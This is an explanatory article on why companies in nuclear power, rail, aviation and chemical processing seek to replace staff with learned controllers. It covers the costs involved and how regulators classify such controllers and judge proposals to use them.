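# Economic pressure for autonomy in safety-critical industries and how regulators respond

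## Controllers, protection systems and the bodies that license them

In safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, railways, aviation and chemical processing, a failure of equipment or judgement can kill people or make land uninhabitable. Companies in these industries employ many people to watch and occasionally step in, such as reactor operators, second pilots and track inspectors. The companies pay these people even when nothing goes wrong, so they have a steady commercial reason to give more of the work to machines. For decades the machines followed fixed rules written by engineers. Some companies now propose controllers that learn their behaviour from data or simulation, and whose individual decisions nobody can trace step by step. In most of these industries, a public regulator must approve such controllers before companies can use them.

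Judging such a proposal takes a little control engineering, and one heated tank supplies most of it.

### A heated tank

Hermann Kopetz's textbook *Real-Time Systems* (1997) gives the example of a vessel of liquid heated by steam from a pipe, with a valve that sets how much steam flows. The liquid has to stay at a temperature chosen by the operator (the set point), say 80 °C. A sensor measures the liquid's temperature. A controller, here a small computer, compares the reading with the set point and works out a new valve position from the difference. An actuator, the motor on the valve, moves it, and the loop starts again. Kopetz's rule of thumb is that the time between readings should be less than a tenth of the time the liquid takes to climb to a new temperature after a change in steam flow. If that climb takes ten minutes, the controller needs a reading at least once a minute.

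A loop that slow gives the operator time to pick the set point, watch a display and respond to alarms. Many other loops run in milliseconds, and Kopetz points out that nobody can intervene in them in time, even in an emergency.

A protection system sits below the operator and the controller. Its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than to run the tank well, and it consists of trips and interlocks. A trip shuts off the steam when it detects that the liquid has passed a fixed limit, say 90 °C. An interlock blocks a dangerous command from either the operator or the controller before it takes effect. The tank's trip would have its own temperature sensor, logic and shut-off valve, so that one broken sensor could not disable both the controller and the trip. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes the same arrangement for a tank that might overflow.

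*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures that show why plants install a trip as well as a controller and an operator. The owner of an ordinary control system may claim no better than one failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. An operator answering an alarm is typically assumed to respond wrongly one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. Engineers call this figure a probability of failure on demand. If every controller failure overheats the tank and the operator misses one alarm in ten, a tank will overheat without the operator stopping it about once in 114 years. At a site with a hundred such tanks, this would happen nearly every year.

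Reactors have the same division. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities lists the reactor control system separately from the reactor protection system, which can scram the reactor (shut it down at once).

### Written rules and trained networks

An engineer could write the tank's controller in a few lines of code that open the valve 5 per cent further for every degree below 80 °C and close it above 85 °C. If the plant's requirements include "the liquid shall stay below 90 °C", she can point to the line that implements it and to the test that exercised that line. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, calls for tracing in both directions, from each requirement to the code and from the code to the requirements.

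A learned controller for the same tank might be a small neural network with three inputs: the temperature, how fast the temperature is changing, and the steam pressure. These feed four intermediate nodes, each of which multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant together, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A final node combines the four results into a valve position, and the whole controller is defined by 21 weights and constants.

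Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, sets the network's 21 numbers. They start at random values, and the network runs a simulated tank. A scoring program adds points for each minute the tank stays within a degree of 80 and deducts many for overheating. Over many thousands of runs, the training program adjusts the numbers towards values that score better. The engineers freeze the numbers once they are satisfied with the result, without anyone having written a rule about 85 degrees.

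The engineer can still print the 21 numbers and compute the valve position for any reading by hand, but she cannot find the one that keeps the liquid below 90 °C, because none of them does that alone. If she discovers a flaw, she has no line of code to correct and must train the network again, which may change all 21 numbers. With so small a network, she could at least check the output by plotting it over the whole range of inputs. She could not do that with a network of thousands of weights, the case that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). In conventional engineering, the FAA explains, designers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can justify the step. In a trained network, the weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements, and designers cannot derive them from the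 requirements above in a way they can justify. Such a controller is non-explainable, which means that nobody can trace its individual decisions to reasons that an engineer could check.

Sources disagree about what makes trained networks hard to certify. Once the tank controller's 21 numbers are frozen, the same reading gives the same valve position every time, and the FAA accordingly classes frozen networks as fixed and deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on aviation certification, argues that DO-178C assumes the same input will always give the same output and that a trained network violates this, which is wrong for the tank. The paper is more convincing when it quotes an earlier aviation report's statement that the link between requirement and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". The engineer can report that the liquid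 stayed below 90 °C in every one of a million simulated runs, but she cannot show from the design why it had to.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", meaning frozen networks, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. Each new version of a frozen network can undergo a safety assessment before it is used in flight, which is impossible for a network that changes itself between flights. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic.

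Loss of traceability also makes operators a weaker safeguard. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they supervise and notice when one misbehaves, as the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC point out in their joint *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Many AI systems give operators little basis for judging whether they are working correctly, so some operators will doubt a controller that is right and others will stop checking one that is usually right. The three regulators also remind applicants that engineering standards favour the simplest technology that will do the job. A few lines of code can hold a tank at 80 °C, so a company that wants to use a neural network there needs a reason, such as a worthwhile saving in steam.

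### Automation and autonomy

The same three regulators distinguish automation from autonomy. They define automation as acting on a specific task according to rules fixed in advance, and autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service. A reactor protection system acts without human approval, but it is still automation because engineers fixed its limits beforehand. Using AI does not necessarily make a system autonomous either. The regulators allow that much AI only advises people, and that a system could be autonomous without AI.

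Aviation defines autonomy differently. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reserves the word for a system that can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. It calls a system that only runs without people under specified conditions "advanced automation". A manufacturer could therefore truthfully describe the same product as autonomous to a nuclear regulator and as not autonomous to EASA. The nuclear definition is more useful for judging evidence because it depends on whether engineers foresaw a situation, which largely determines whether they tested for it.

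Authority is distinct from autonomy. EASA defines it as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from anyone else involved in the operation. The trip on the tank has complete authority over one valve but no autonomy. A neural network that suggests valve positions to the operator may have some autonomy, but it has no authority until someone connects it to the valve. Many arrangements fall between these extremes, and several industries grade them on scales of autonomy.

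NRC staff define "autonomous" strictly when they apply it to a whole plant. The *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), their planning document about very small reactors, uses the term for a plant that can generally operate and perform its safety functions without a human operator. The plant must do so even when communications fail, and must compensate for its own failures without outside help. In "remote" operation, human operators run the plant from beyond the site boundary, possibly from a control room shared by several reactors. Developers have told the NRC that they are interested in both kinds of operation.

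### Safe states

The tank's trip works because the liquid cools by itself once the steam is shut off. A condition like this, in which a system can be left without harm, is called a safe state. Kopetz calls a system fail-safe if engineers can identify a safe state and the system can reach it quickly after a failure. Railway signalling is the standard example, because stopping all the trains and turning every signal red puts the railway in a safe state. Designers of a fail-safe system can use a cheap safeguard called a watchdog, a separate device that checks for a regular signal from the computer and forces the safe state if the signal doesn't arrive.

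Kopetz argues that fail-safety is a property of the system being controlled, not of the computer. Better software cannot create a safe state for a vehicle that physically has none.

How safe a fail-safe state is depends on the circumstances. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions from several industries and finds that they conflict. Under the most careful definition it reports, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a component is fail-safe only with respect to a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. A stopped train is safe from hitting the train ahead, but its passengers are in danger if it has stopped in a burning tunnel. Closing the steam valve on a steam-heated tank would not be enough if the tank held chemicals that give off heat as they react. HSE distinguishes passive protective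 actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical that halts the reaction or supplying emergency cooling. Active measures need electricity, water or pumps, which may have failed by then.

Inserting a reactor's control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, and NRC design criteria require the protection system to fail into a safe state or another condition that the designer has shown to be acceptable. But US licensing rules refer to the capability both to shut a reactor down and to keep it in a safe shutdown condition. The second is harder because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

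Safe states also cost money when a system enters them needlessly. A stopped train earns a railway nothing, so there is always pressure to reduce stops. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports simulations of a train that used AI to recognise signals. With no safeguards added, the train was safe in 100 per cent of runs because it halted at the first stop signal the software falsely detected and never got far enough to detect a real one. When the simulation included a check against the known positions of signals, between 63 and 83 per cent of runs were safe, depending on the configuration, and the train could still overrun a signal that the software missed.

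An airliner in cruise cannot simply stop when something fails. Shutting down the flight controls at 11,000 metres would cause an accident, and the nearest suitable runway may be more than an hour away. Kopetz calls such applications fail-operational, meaning that the computer must keep providing at least a minimum of service after a failure. A company proposing a learned controller for a train can cite the brakes as a safeguard against many possible failures, but a company proposing one for an aircraft has to show what will keep the aircraft flying until it lands.

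### Who decides

The NRC licenses commercial power reactors in the United States, as the ONR does in Britain and the CNSC in Canada. The three agencies cooperate on AI, but acceptance by one does not bind the others. The Department of Energy or the Department of War can instead authorise American demonstration reactors. Under a final NRC rule, a company that later applies for a commercial licence can use such an authorisation to help demonstrate its design's safety functions.

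The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the US Department of Transportation, regulates mainly through rules that apply to every railroad. For aircraft, the FAA certifies designs in the United States and EASA does so for the European Union. EASA has also begun adding AI to its rules, proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Both agencies deal with companies, a point the FAA stresses. In its roadmap, the FAA tells staff and industry to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a colleague, since software "is not accountable for anything" and any responsibility taken from the pilot moves to the designer.

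Chemical and other process plants are the exception, because for most of them no agency approves the control system before it goes live. They are instead covered by general safety law. In the United States this includes the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and in Britain the regulations on major accident hazards, which require the most hazardous sites to submit a safety report for assessment. Regulators inspect plants and can stop work they find dangerous. HSE observes that most major companies have developed internal standards for how reliable their safety-related systems must be, alongside the international standard IEC 61508. Unlike the operator of a power reactor, the owner of the heated tank could therefore install a learned controller largely on the judgement of the company's own engineers.

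### Licences, certificates, waivers and exemptions

A licence allows a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids, under conditions that apply for as long as the activity continues. American power reactors run under NRC operating licences, whose conditions include minimum staffing.

A certificate records a regulator's finding that a design, a machine or a person meets published requirements. An aircraft design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA, an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can incorporate AI. The NRC also certifies standard reactor designs. A developer can obtain this certification before anyone has chosen a site, but a company still needs a licence to operate a reactor.

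Waivers and exemptions excuse someone from a rule that stays in force for everybody else. Agencies choose between the two words mostly by custom. The FRA may grant a waiver when it is in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety. An applicant for an NRC exemption must show, among other things, that the exemption poses no undue risk to public health and that special circumstances justify it. A company that petitions the FAA for an exemption must explain why the exemption would not reduce safety, or how its alternative would be at least as safe as the rule.

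Proposals to operate without people often come as exemption requests, because the rules assume that people are present. In July 2025, NRC staff were planning guidance on how to review remote and autonomous operation under the existing licensing rules, including the exemption requests they expected.

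## Working out what fewer staff and inspections would save

A company that asks for one of these exemptions usually expects to save money, and often gives a figure. Whoever judges the request should be able to recalculate that figure, identify which jobs it depends on, and subtract what the company will have to spend to operate without them.

### One post at two reactors

A post that somebody must fill day and night, such as a seat in a control room, needs about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works roughly 1,800 of them. If each employee costs the company $200,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the post costs $1 million a year. A 1,000 MW reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so the post adds about $0.13 to the cost of each MWh. A 5 MW reactor that runs at the same rate generates about 39,400 MWh a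 year, so the same post adds about $25 per MWh.

The pressure to cut staff is therefore strongest on small units, because the number of safety posts does not fall with the size of the machine. For example, according to the NRC, several potential applicants for microreactors (reactors of up to about 20 MW of heat) want fire brigades smaller than the traditional five people. If those five had no other duties, staffing the brigade round the clock would take 25 employees and add about $127 per MWh at the 5 MW reactor, compared with 63 cents per MWh at the large reactor.

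These assumptions are close to the ones engineers use. Naranjo de Candido, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors*, also count five employees per post, which is normal practice in the US nuclear industry. They add overtime, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax to a wage of $110,000 to get $178,500 per person, so counting wages alone would understate the saving by more than a third.

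### What reactor operators pay now

Generating power in American reactors cost an average of $31.76 per MWh in 2023, according to *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. That figure covers fuel, capital spending and operations, but excludes property taxes, depreciation, interest and returns to investors. Operations accounted for $19.38 of that total. Labour cost the industry nearly $10.5 billion, or about $13.60 per MWh, using output inferred from the report's other figures.

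A conventional nuclear plant employs 500 to 1,000 people, so removing one control-room post from a 1,000 MW reactor would cut its generating cost by only about 0.4 per cent. Operators have saved much more by other means, cutting operating costs per MWh by a third after inflation between 2012 and 2023 without giving machines control of their reactors. Sharing staff also reduces operating costs, which averaged $18.03 per MWh at sites with several reactors and $25.40 at sites with one.

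Microreactors have no operating fleet, so their costs are projections. Hanna, Al-Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Microreactor Economics*, estimate that the first units of three designs would generate electricity at $330 to $980 per MWh, and later units at $160 to $450. These estimates are still changing. In 2024, Idaho National Laboratory projected about $120 per MWh for later units of a 20 MW liquid-metal design. Hanna and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, now estimate $160 for that type.

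The group's longer report, *A Bottom-Up Cost Estimation Tool for Nuclear Microreactors* (Hanna, Al-Dawood and colleagues, 2025), breaks down staff costs for a reactor with no on-site operators. They total about $1.1 million a year, including $950,000 for security guards, $120,000 for remote monitoring technicians and only $6,400 for operators. For the liquid-metal design, this is about $21 per MWh, of which guards account for $18. A better controller would not replace the guards, so a developer who counts all staff costs as potential savings from autonomy overstates what it could save.

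Staff costs also barely fall as a manufacturer builds more units. The report puts them at $1.1 million for both a first unit and one built after a hundred others, while mass production roughly halves the total cost of power. Staff costs therefore rise from about 6 per cent of the liquid-metal reactor's cost to about 13 per cent. A developer that makes its hardware cheaper will have more reason to ask for fewer staff.

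### What comes off the saving

Naranjo de Candido and colleagues follow one small reactor through four stages of staffing. They count only guards, operators and the workers who check equipment. They model the plant on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research reactor, which has 250 sensors.

| Arrangement | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Staff cost ($m a year) | New equipment and data links ($m a year) | Total ($m a year) |
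|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, operators and maintenance workers on site | 22 | 3.93 | none | 3.93 |
| No guards (the reference case) | 12 | 2.14 | none | 2.14 |
| Instruments replace routine checks; operators stay | 5 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Nobody permanently on site | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Moving from the reference case to the empty site saves the company $1.76 million a year, or 82 per cent. For the 5 MW reactor in the earlier example, this would be about $45 per MWh. But $1.09 million of the saving comes at the third stage, when instruments take over the checking and human operators still control the reactor's power. Autonomous control and remote monitoring together add the other $0.67 million. A company could therefore make most of this saving without seeking any authority for its controller.

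To compare equipment with salaries, the study turns a purchase price into a yearly cost:

yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−t)

Here r is the company's cost of capital and t is the life of the equipment in years. At 8 per cent over ten years, each dollar of equipment costs about 15 cents a year, so the $500,000 of hardware for sending data off site costs about $75,000 a year. In the paper, tripling the price of the control equipment still left a saving of 61 per cent, down from 82 per cent.

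The estimated cost of the remote centre looks too low, though. The study assumes that each reactor has 24 incidents a year lasting four hours each, and divides that time by the 1,790 hours an employee works. This gives 0.05 of a remote monitor per reactor, from which the study concludes that one worker could watch 20 reactors. The calculation covers the hours spent on incidents but not the hours spent waiting for them. Staffing one seat day and night takes five employees, so with 20 reactors per seat, each reactor would cost about $45,000 a year to monitor, compared with about $9,000 in the study. That is still a small part of the saving. A more important question, which the study leaves open, is whether one person can watch 20 reactors, since two could have trouble at once.

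Assurance, or showing a regulator that the new arrangement is safe, could cost far more, and the study does not include it. Suppose that testing and documenting a learned controller costs $10 million. Spread over ten years at 8 per cent, this is about $1.5 million a year, more than a single reactor would save by cutting a $1 million post. Across a hundred identical reactors, the cost would be $15,000 a year for each. Companies therefore want one approval to cover a whole fleet. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the NRC and industry expect the proposed US microreactor rule to save $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, mostly through fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews.

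The applicant should also credit a learned controller only with what it saves beyond the best conventional system. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues say AI may help with tuning and data analysis, but their cost model does not require a neural network. General Electric already offers autonomous operation for power plants of up to 53 MW. If a controller with written rules could remove the same staff post, a learned controller would save nothing on staff and would add its own assurance costs.

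### Inspections and repairs

The same study shows how to convert inspection time into staffing needs. Workers check each of the 250 sensors three times a shift, spending a total of two minutes per sensor, which adds up to 8.3 hours of work in every eight-hour shift. A longer weekly check of 16 minutes per sensor adds 67 hours a week, enough work for two more full-time workers. The authors estimated these times using their own judgement, so an applicant should replace them with records from a real plant.

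Staffing savings come in steps because only whole posts can be cut. Instruments that remove 8.3 hours of checking per shift can eliminate a post and its five salaries, but removing three hours may not eliminate any posts, because someone still has to be there for the other five hours. The study finds that with fewer than about 100 sensors, automating the checks while keeping operators on site costs more than it saves.

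Checking equipment is also only part of maintenance. Sensors can show that a pump is wearing out, but someone must still travel to the site and replace it, and the study excludes repairs. It also excludes changes in how often the reactor is available. Better monitoring might prevent breakdowns, or false alarms might send crews on unnecessary trips. The savings from fewer inspections therefore need a separate estimate, which should weigh the inspectors' hours and equipment downtime saved against the cost of sensors, false alarms and follow-up visits. Railroads that seek waivers from scheduled inspections should have to produce the same kind of estimate.

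### Train crews

Chansky and Schultz (2024) explain in *Tracking productivity in line-haul railroads*, an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that US freight railroads need a fairly fixed amount of track, locomotives and fuel to move a given load, which leaves staff as the main cost they can cut. Train crews have already shrunk from as many as five people to two, an engineer who drives and a conductor.

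The railroads' trade association says one-person crews would save $264.7 million over the first ten years, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. This is an old industry estimate, from a 2016 analysis by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The saving is surprisingly small, averaging $26.5 million a year. Oliver Wyman's *The Path To Long-Term Shareholder Value For Rail Is Growth* puts the industry's 2022 revenue at $95 billion, so the saving would be about three cents in every $100 of revenue. Total labour costs were just under $23 in every $100 in 2021.

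At $200,000 per person, $26.5 million would pay for about 130 people, in an industry that employed 158,800 in 2019. The estimate is most likely so small because it assumes a gradual start, with most of the saving coming after the tenth year. Interpreting it would also require the figures for later years and the number of conductor jobs that would be cut.

Some of the cost would remain. The association told FreightWaves that railroads would probably station mobile staff on the ground in some remote areas and keep two people on some trains carrying hazardous materials. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) also sets conditions on the one-person operations it allows. Depending on the operation, a railroad may have to track the train's location, stay in regular contact with the crew member, and fit an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer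 stops responding.

The large railroads cannot collect the saving yet. The FRA's rule generally requires two-person crews, and Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reports that a divided appeals court has upheld it. Even without the rule, the railroads would have to renegotiate their labour agreements. When the FRA issued the rule, Vantuono pointed out in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that these agreements already kept every large railroad from running one-person crews. Unions could ask for part of the saving in return for agreeing to smaller crews.

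### Relief pilots

Airlines carry one or two relief pilots on long flights so that the pilots can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. EASA has studied letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which could make some relief pilots unnecessary. EASA lists efficiency and the industry's needs among its reasons for the study, but gives no monetary figure for either.

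As an illustration, a pilot who costs $300,000 a year and flies 750 hours costs $400 per flying hour. Leaving one relief pilot off a 12-hour flight would save $4,800, or $16 for each of 300 passengers, plus the cost of a hotel room at the destination. An airline would save nothing on short flights, which carry no relief pilot.

The airline would have to subtract from this saving the cost of a new cockpit that reduces the pilot's workload and detects incapacity, and possibly the cost of assistance from the ground. EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. An airline that includes this saving in its business plan is assuming that unproven equipment will work.

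### Process plants

Chemical plants have control-room posts too, but a learned controller there may be worth its cost without removing any of them. It can save energy, avoid downtime and reduce off-specification product, which fails the customer's requirements and has to be reworked or sold cheaply. The steam savings reported for a learned controller at an ENEOS plant in Japan are an example of energy savings.

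An illustrative unit uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour for 8,000 hours a year. At $30 a tonne, the steam costs $2.4 million a year, so a 10 per cent cut would save $240,000. The unit makes 50,000 tonnes of product a year, of which 2 per cent is off-specification. If each off-specification tonne loses $200, halving the waste would save another $100,000. The unit makes about 150 tonnes a day, so at a margin of $300 a tonne, each day of downtime costs $45,000, and eight extra days would cancel both savings.

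Better control can increase downtime if owners use it to run equipment closer to its safety limits. Suppose the heated tank produced faster when it ran hotter. An owner whose controller held the temperature within one degree instead of five could raise the set point from 80 °C to 86 °C, closer to the trip at 90 °C. The tank would earn more each hour, but a smaller disturbance could shut it down. An estimate that counts the extra production should use the number of trips expected at the new set point.

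### When there is nobody to hire

Companies sometimes argue that they cannot find staff, which is different from arguing that staff cost too much. Automating an unfilled post saves no salary, because the company isn't paying one. The company gains the production or service it would otherwise have to give up. A company that counts both the salary and the lost production for the same post is counting the benefit twice.

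The alternative is higher pay, and its cost per MWh again depends on the reactor's size. Raising pay by a fifth for the five people in the earlier example would cost $200,000 a year, which is less than three cents per MWh at the 1,000 MW reactor and about $5 per MWh at the small one. Remote sites add to the cost. *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors* argues that stationing highly trained people there may be too expensive, and that companies could put a remote control centre where workers are available and leave the reactor where customers need the energy.

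Offering more money does not immediately produce trained workers. American railroads had already been shedding staff for years when the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020, and they cut employment by 13.2 per cent that year. When demand returned in 2021 they tried to rehire, but Chansky and Schultz report that employment kept falling despite higher pay and signing bonuses. New workers needed three months to a year of training, and exhausted employees were quitting. Some companies then proposed smaller crews to get more from their remaining staff. A regulator who hears that staff are scarce should ask whether the applicant's own cuts caused the shortage.

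### Who keeps the saving and who bears the risk

Even a correct estimate of a company's saving may be a poor guide to whether the change is worthwhile, because the company keeps the money while neighbours, passengers and taxpayers bear part of the harm of any accident. Economists would expect such a company to automate too readily.

Suppose removing a post saves $1 million a year but makes an accident slightly more likely. The accident would do $1 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. The company gains as long as the added chance of an accident stays below 1 in 100 a year, but society as a whole gains only if it stays below 1 in 1,000. Between those two rates, the company profits from a change that does more harm than good.

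Liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, only partly closes this gap. A company cannot pay out more than it owns and is insured for, so a start-up with one reactor has less to lose than a large utility. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also caps what reactor owners must pay for a nuclear accident. Insurance would help if premiums rose with the risk, but insurers set prices largely from past claims, and a new kind of controller has no claims history. Until it has one, an insurer may charge two plants the same even if one is much more dangerous, or refuse to cover either.

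Lost production is a stronger restraint, at least on large plants. At $40 per MWh, a 1,000 MW reactor loses $960,000 of sales for each day it is shut, so one extra day of outage a year would cancel nearly all the saving from one post. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the owner typically also has to buy replacement power, often for more than its own power would have earned. The 5 MW reactor, selling at $160 per MWh, loses only about $19,000 a day, so it could be shut for 52 extra days a year before it lost what the post had cost. The reactors that gain most from cutting staff therefore also lose the least money in an outage, although a small reactor also contains less radioactive material to release.

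The pressure to avoid needless stops also discourages necessary ones, since both cost the company the same per day.

Reputation also works unevenly, because accidents damage competitors who had nothing to do with them. After Fukushima, American reactor owners had to pay for safety upgrades, and the Nuclear Energy Institute says this spending peaked at $1.41 billion in 2015. This gives an industry good reason to police its members, but a company deciding whether to cut one post has no reason to include its rivals' future costs. A company that expects to go bankrupt without the saving may not worry much about its own reputation either.

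The railroads' staff cuts are a real example, though of delays rather than accidents. From 2012 to 2019 operating expenses fell by 10.4 percentage points as a share of revenue, which pleased shareholders. When freight surged in 2021, the railroads had little spare capacity, and Union Pacific had to pause a West Coast service for a week. Much of the harm fell on customers and overworked employees. The market also penalised the railroads, but only after years of savings. Their traffic at the end of 2021 was still well below its 2018 peak, while trucking had recovered better.

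On the other hand, companies will adopt a controller too slowly if it is safer than the people it replaces, because they pay for it while others get part of the benefit. Critics of the crew rule added that higher rail costs could push freight onto trucks, which may be more dangerous. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that it estimated a lower cost for the rule and did not expect such a shift. The mismatch between who gains and who pays therefore does not show that a given proposal is dangerous, but it does make a company's willingness to go ahead weak evidence of safety, especially when the firm is small and the possible accident is rare and severe.

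Regulators often have to weigh a saving in dollars against a risit that has no dollar estimate. The FRA described the benefits of its crew rule only in words because it lacked the data to estimate them in dollars, and the railroads responded that the agency had no data showing one-person crews to be unsafe. Regulators can instead calculate how much extra risk would cancel the saving. One additional $1 billion accident every 38 years would cancel a saving of $26.5 million a year. An applicant would then have to show that removing the second crew member adds less risk than that across the whole network.

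## Establishing how much authority is requested, and where

The risk a controller can add depends on what it may do without human approval, and applications can easily leave this unclear. A company may call its system "supervised" when the software proposes a new valve position and then moves the valve after thirty seconds unless an operator objects. By EASA's definition, that system has authority because nobody has to approve the move beforehand. The operator has only a veto, which doesn't help if she is busy with something else during those thirty seconds.

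A regulator can avoid arguing over labels by asking for a list of everything the system can output. For each output, the applicant should state whether it takes effect without approval, what the worst possible value would do to the plant, and how much time a person would have to catch it.

### Time to catch a mistake

Suppose the heated tank's alarm sounds at 85 °C and the liquid must stay below 90 °C. With the steam valve wide open, the liquid warms by 1 °C a minute, so the alarm leaves the operator five minutes to act. An operator who needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to find the cause and one to shut the valve has a minute to spare. In a smaller tank that warms by 5 °C a minute, the alarm leaves only one minute, and the same operator could not shut the valve in time.

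The applicant should base this calculation on the worst command the controller can send, even if nobody expects it to send that command. Ordinary equipment can change the result. For example, a mechanical stop that keeps the smaller tank's valve from admitting more than a fifth of the steam would give the operator her five minutes back. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest such limits in their joint paper. If conventional equipment confines an AI system's outputs to a safe range, a regulator may be able to trust the whole arrangement without trusting the AI.

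### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The same paper sorts AI systems by how much their failure would matter and by how much they do without people. The regulators call the second property autonomy, but it is closer to what EASA calls authority, because their scale runs from helping people decide to acting with little or no human intervention.

| | AI informs people's decisions | AI acts, and people supervise or are absent |
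|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can check the output first, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: people may not have time to check |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: the owner must keep the AI up to date and control changes to it |

A tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system falls in region 3. The engineers may have weeks to check its work, but an error they miss could stay hidden until the safety system has to operate. The regulators also warn that if several reactors use the same AI, one flaw could affect all of them. That risk is a difficulty for developers who need a single approval for a whole fleet to be economically viable.

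In region 4, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it doesn't. Applicants will find it hard to show that the AI works properly, because the regulators know of no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. HSE gives a failure rate that owners may claim for an ordinary control system, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a learned one.

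This strengthens the case for the regulators' preference for simple technology. They suggest pairing AI with the simplest equipment that can stop its unknown failures from causing harm. They add that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be "very challenging to justify", and that for others no conventional equipment could intervene effectively. They don't name these uses, and they accept that better verification techniques may one day change this assessment.

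They also describe an opposite case. Workers handle some radioactive materials through a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. An AI system that took over this work might damage the cabinet, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

The model's weak point is the line between the upper and lower rows. The regulators give no number for where a "significant" effect begins, and applicants have a strong incentive to place themselves below it. Indirect effects are also easy to miss. For example, an AI system that reduces turbine maintenance could end up causing more reactor shutdowns. The paper has no legal force as a requirement or as guidance, so regulators still review an applicant in region 4 under the ordinary rules.

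### Aviation levels and railway grades

EASA sorts AI into three levels by its relationship with people: Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 works with a human as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The agency's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 for later. Under this guidance, EASA adjusts the evidence it asks for to the risk. It considers how bad a failure would be separately from the level.

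An international standard grades train automation by listing the jobs involved in running a train, such as keeping trains apart, watching for obstacles, closing doors and dealing with fires, and assigning each to staff or to the system. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the list in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight. At grade 1 the signalling secures the route and keeps trains apart, and the driver does the rest. At grade 2 a driver still watches the track and handles the doors and any emergency. At grade 3 there is no driver and the system has to prevent collisions with people and obstacles, but a member of staff stays on board. At grade 4 there are no staff on board, although people in a control centre may still manage emergencies.

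Nobody designed EASA's levels for chemical plants or the railway grades for valves, so placing three process-plant systems on all the scales takes some judgement:

| System | Nuclear region | EASA level | Nearest railway grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that suggests valve positions to an operator | 1, or 3 if bad advice could endanger the plant | 1 | 1, since the driver still drives |
| Controller that moves the valves | 2, or 4 if a wrong move could endanger the plant | 2 if an operator shares the task, 3 if it runs alone | 2 to 4, depending on what staff still do |
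| Learned shutdown system | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Connecting the adviser to the valve would turn it into the controller in the second row. The contents of the tank determine whether either system belongs in the upper or lower regions. A controller that heats water and is backed by an independent trip may belong in region 2. If the tank holds chemicals that can undergo a runaway reaction the trip cannot stop, the same controller belongs in region 4.

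The learned shutdown system gets the highest rating on the first two scales and nearly the lowest on the third. The nuclear regulators give AI-optimised protection algorithms as an example for region 4. On a railway, automatic equipment already keeps trains apart at grade 1, and a company could replace it with a neural network without changing the grade, because the driver would still have the same jobs. Railway grades, though a good guide to how many staff a line needs, are therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on a controller that nobody can explain.

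A learned shutdown system is also hard to defend as simple, since a conventional trip only compares a reading with a limit. An applicant would do better to keep the conventional trip and let the learned system trigger additional shutdowns but not prevent any. The learned system's worst failure would then be a needless shutdown, which costs money and puts extra demands on the protection equipment but does not leave the plant unprotected.

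### Driverless metros

A company can also ask for full authority in a restricted place. By the end of 2020, 48 cities had fully automated metro lines, according to a count by the transport association UITP quoted in RF Globalnet (2024). These trains run on closed track, where there should be no prams or plastic bags, so they don't need to distinguish between the two as a car on a road would.

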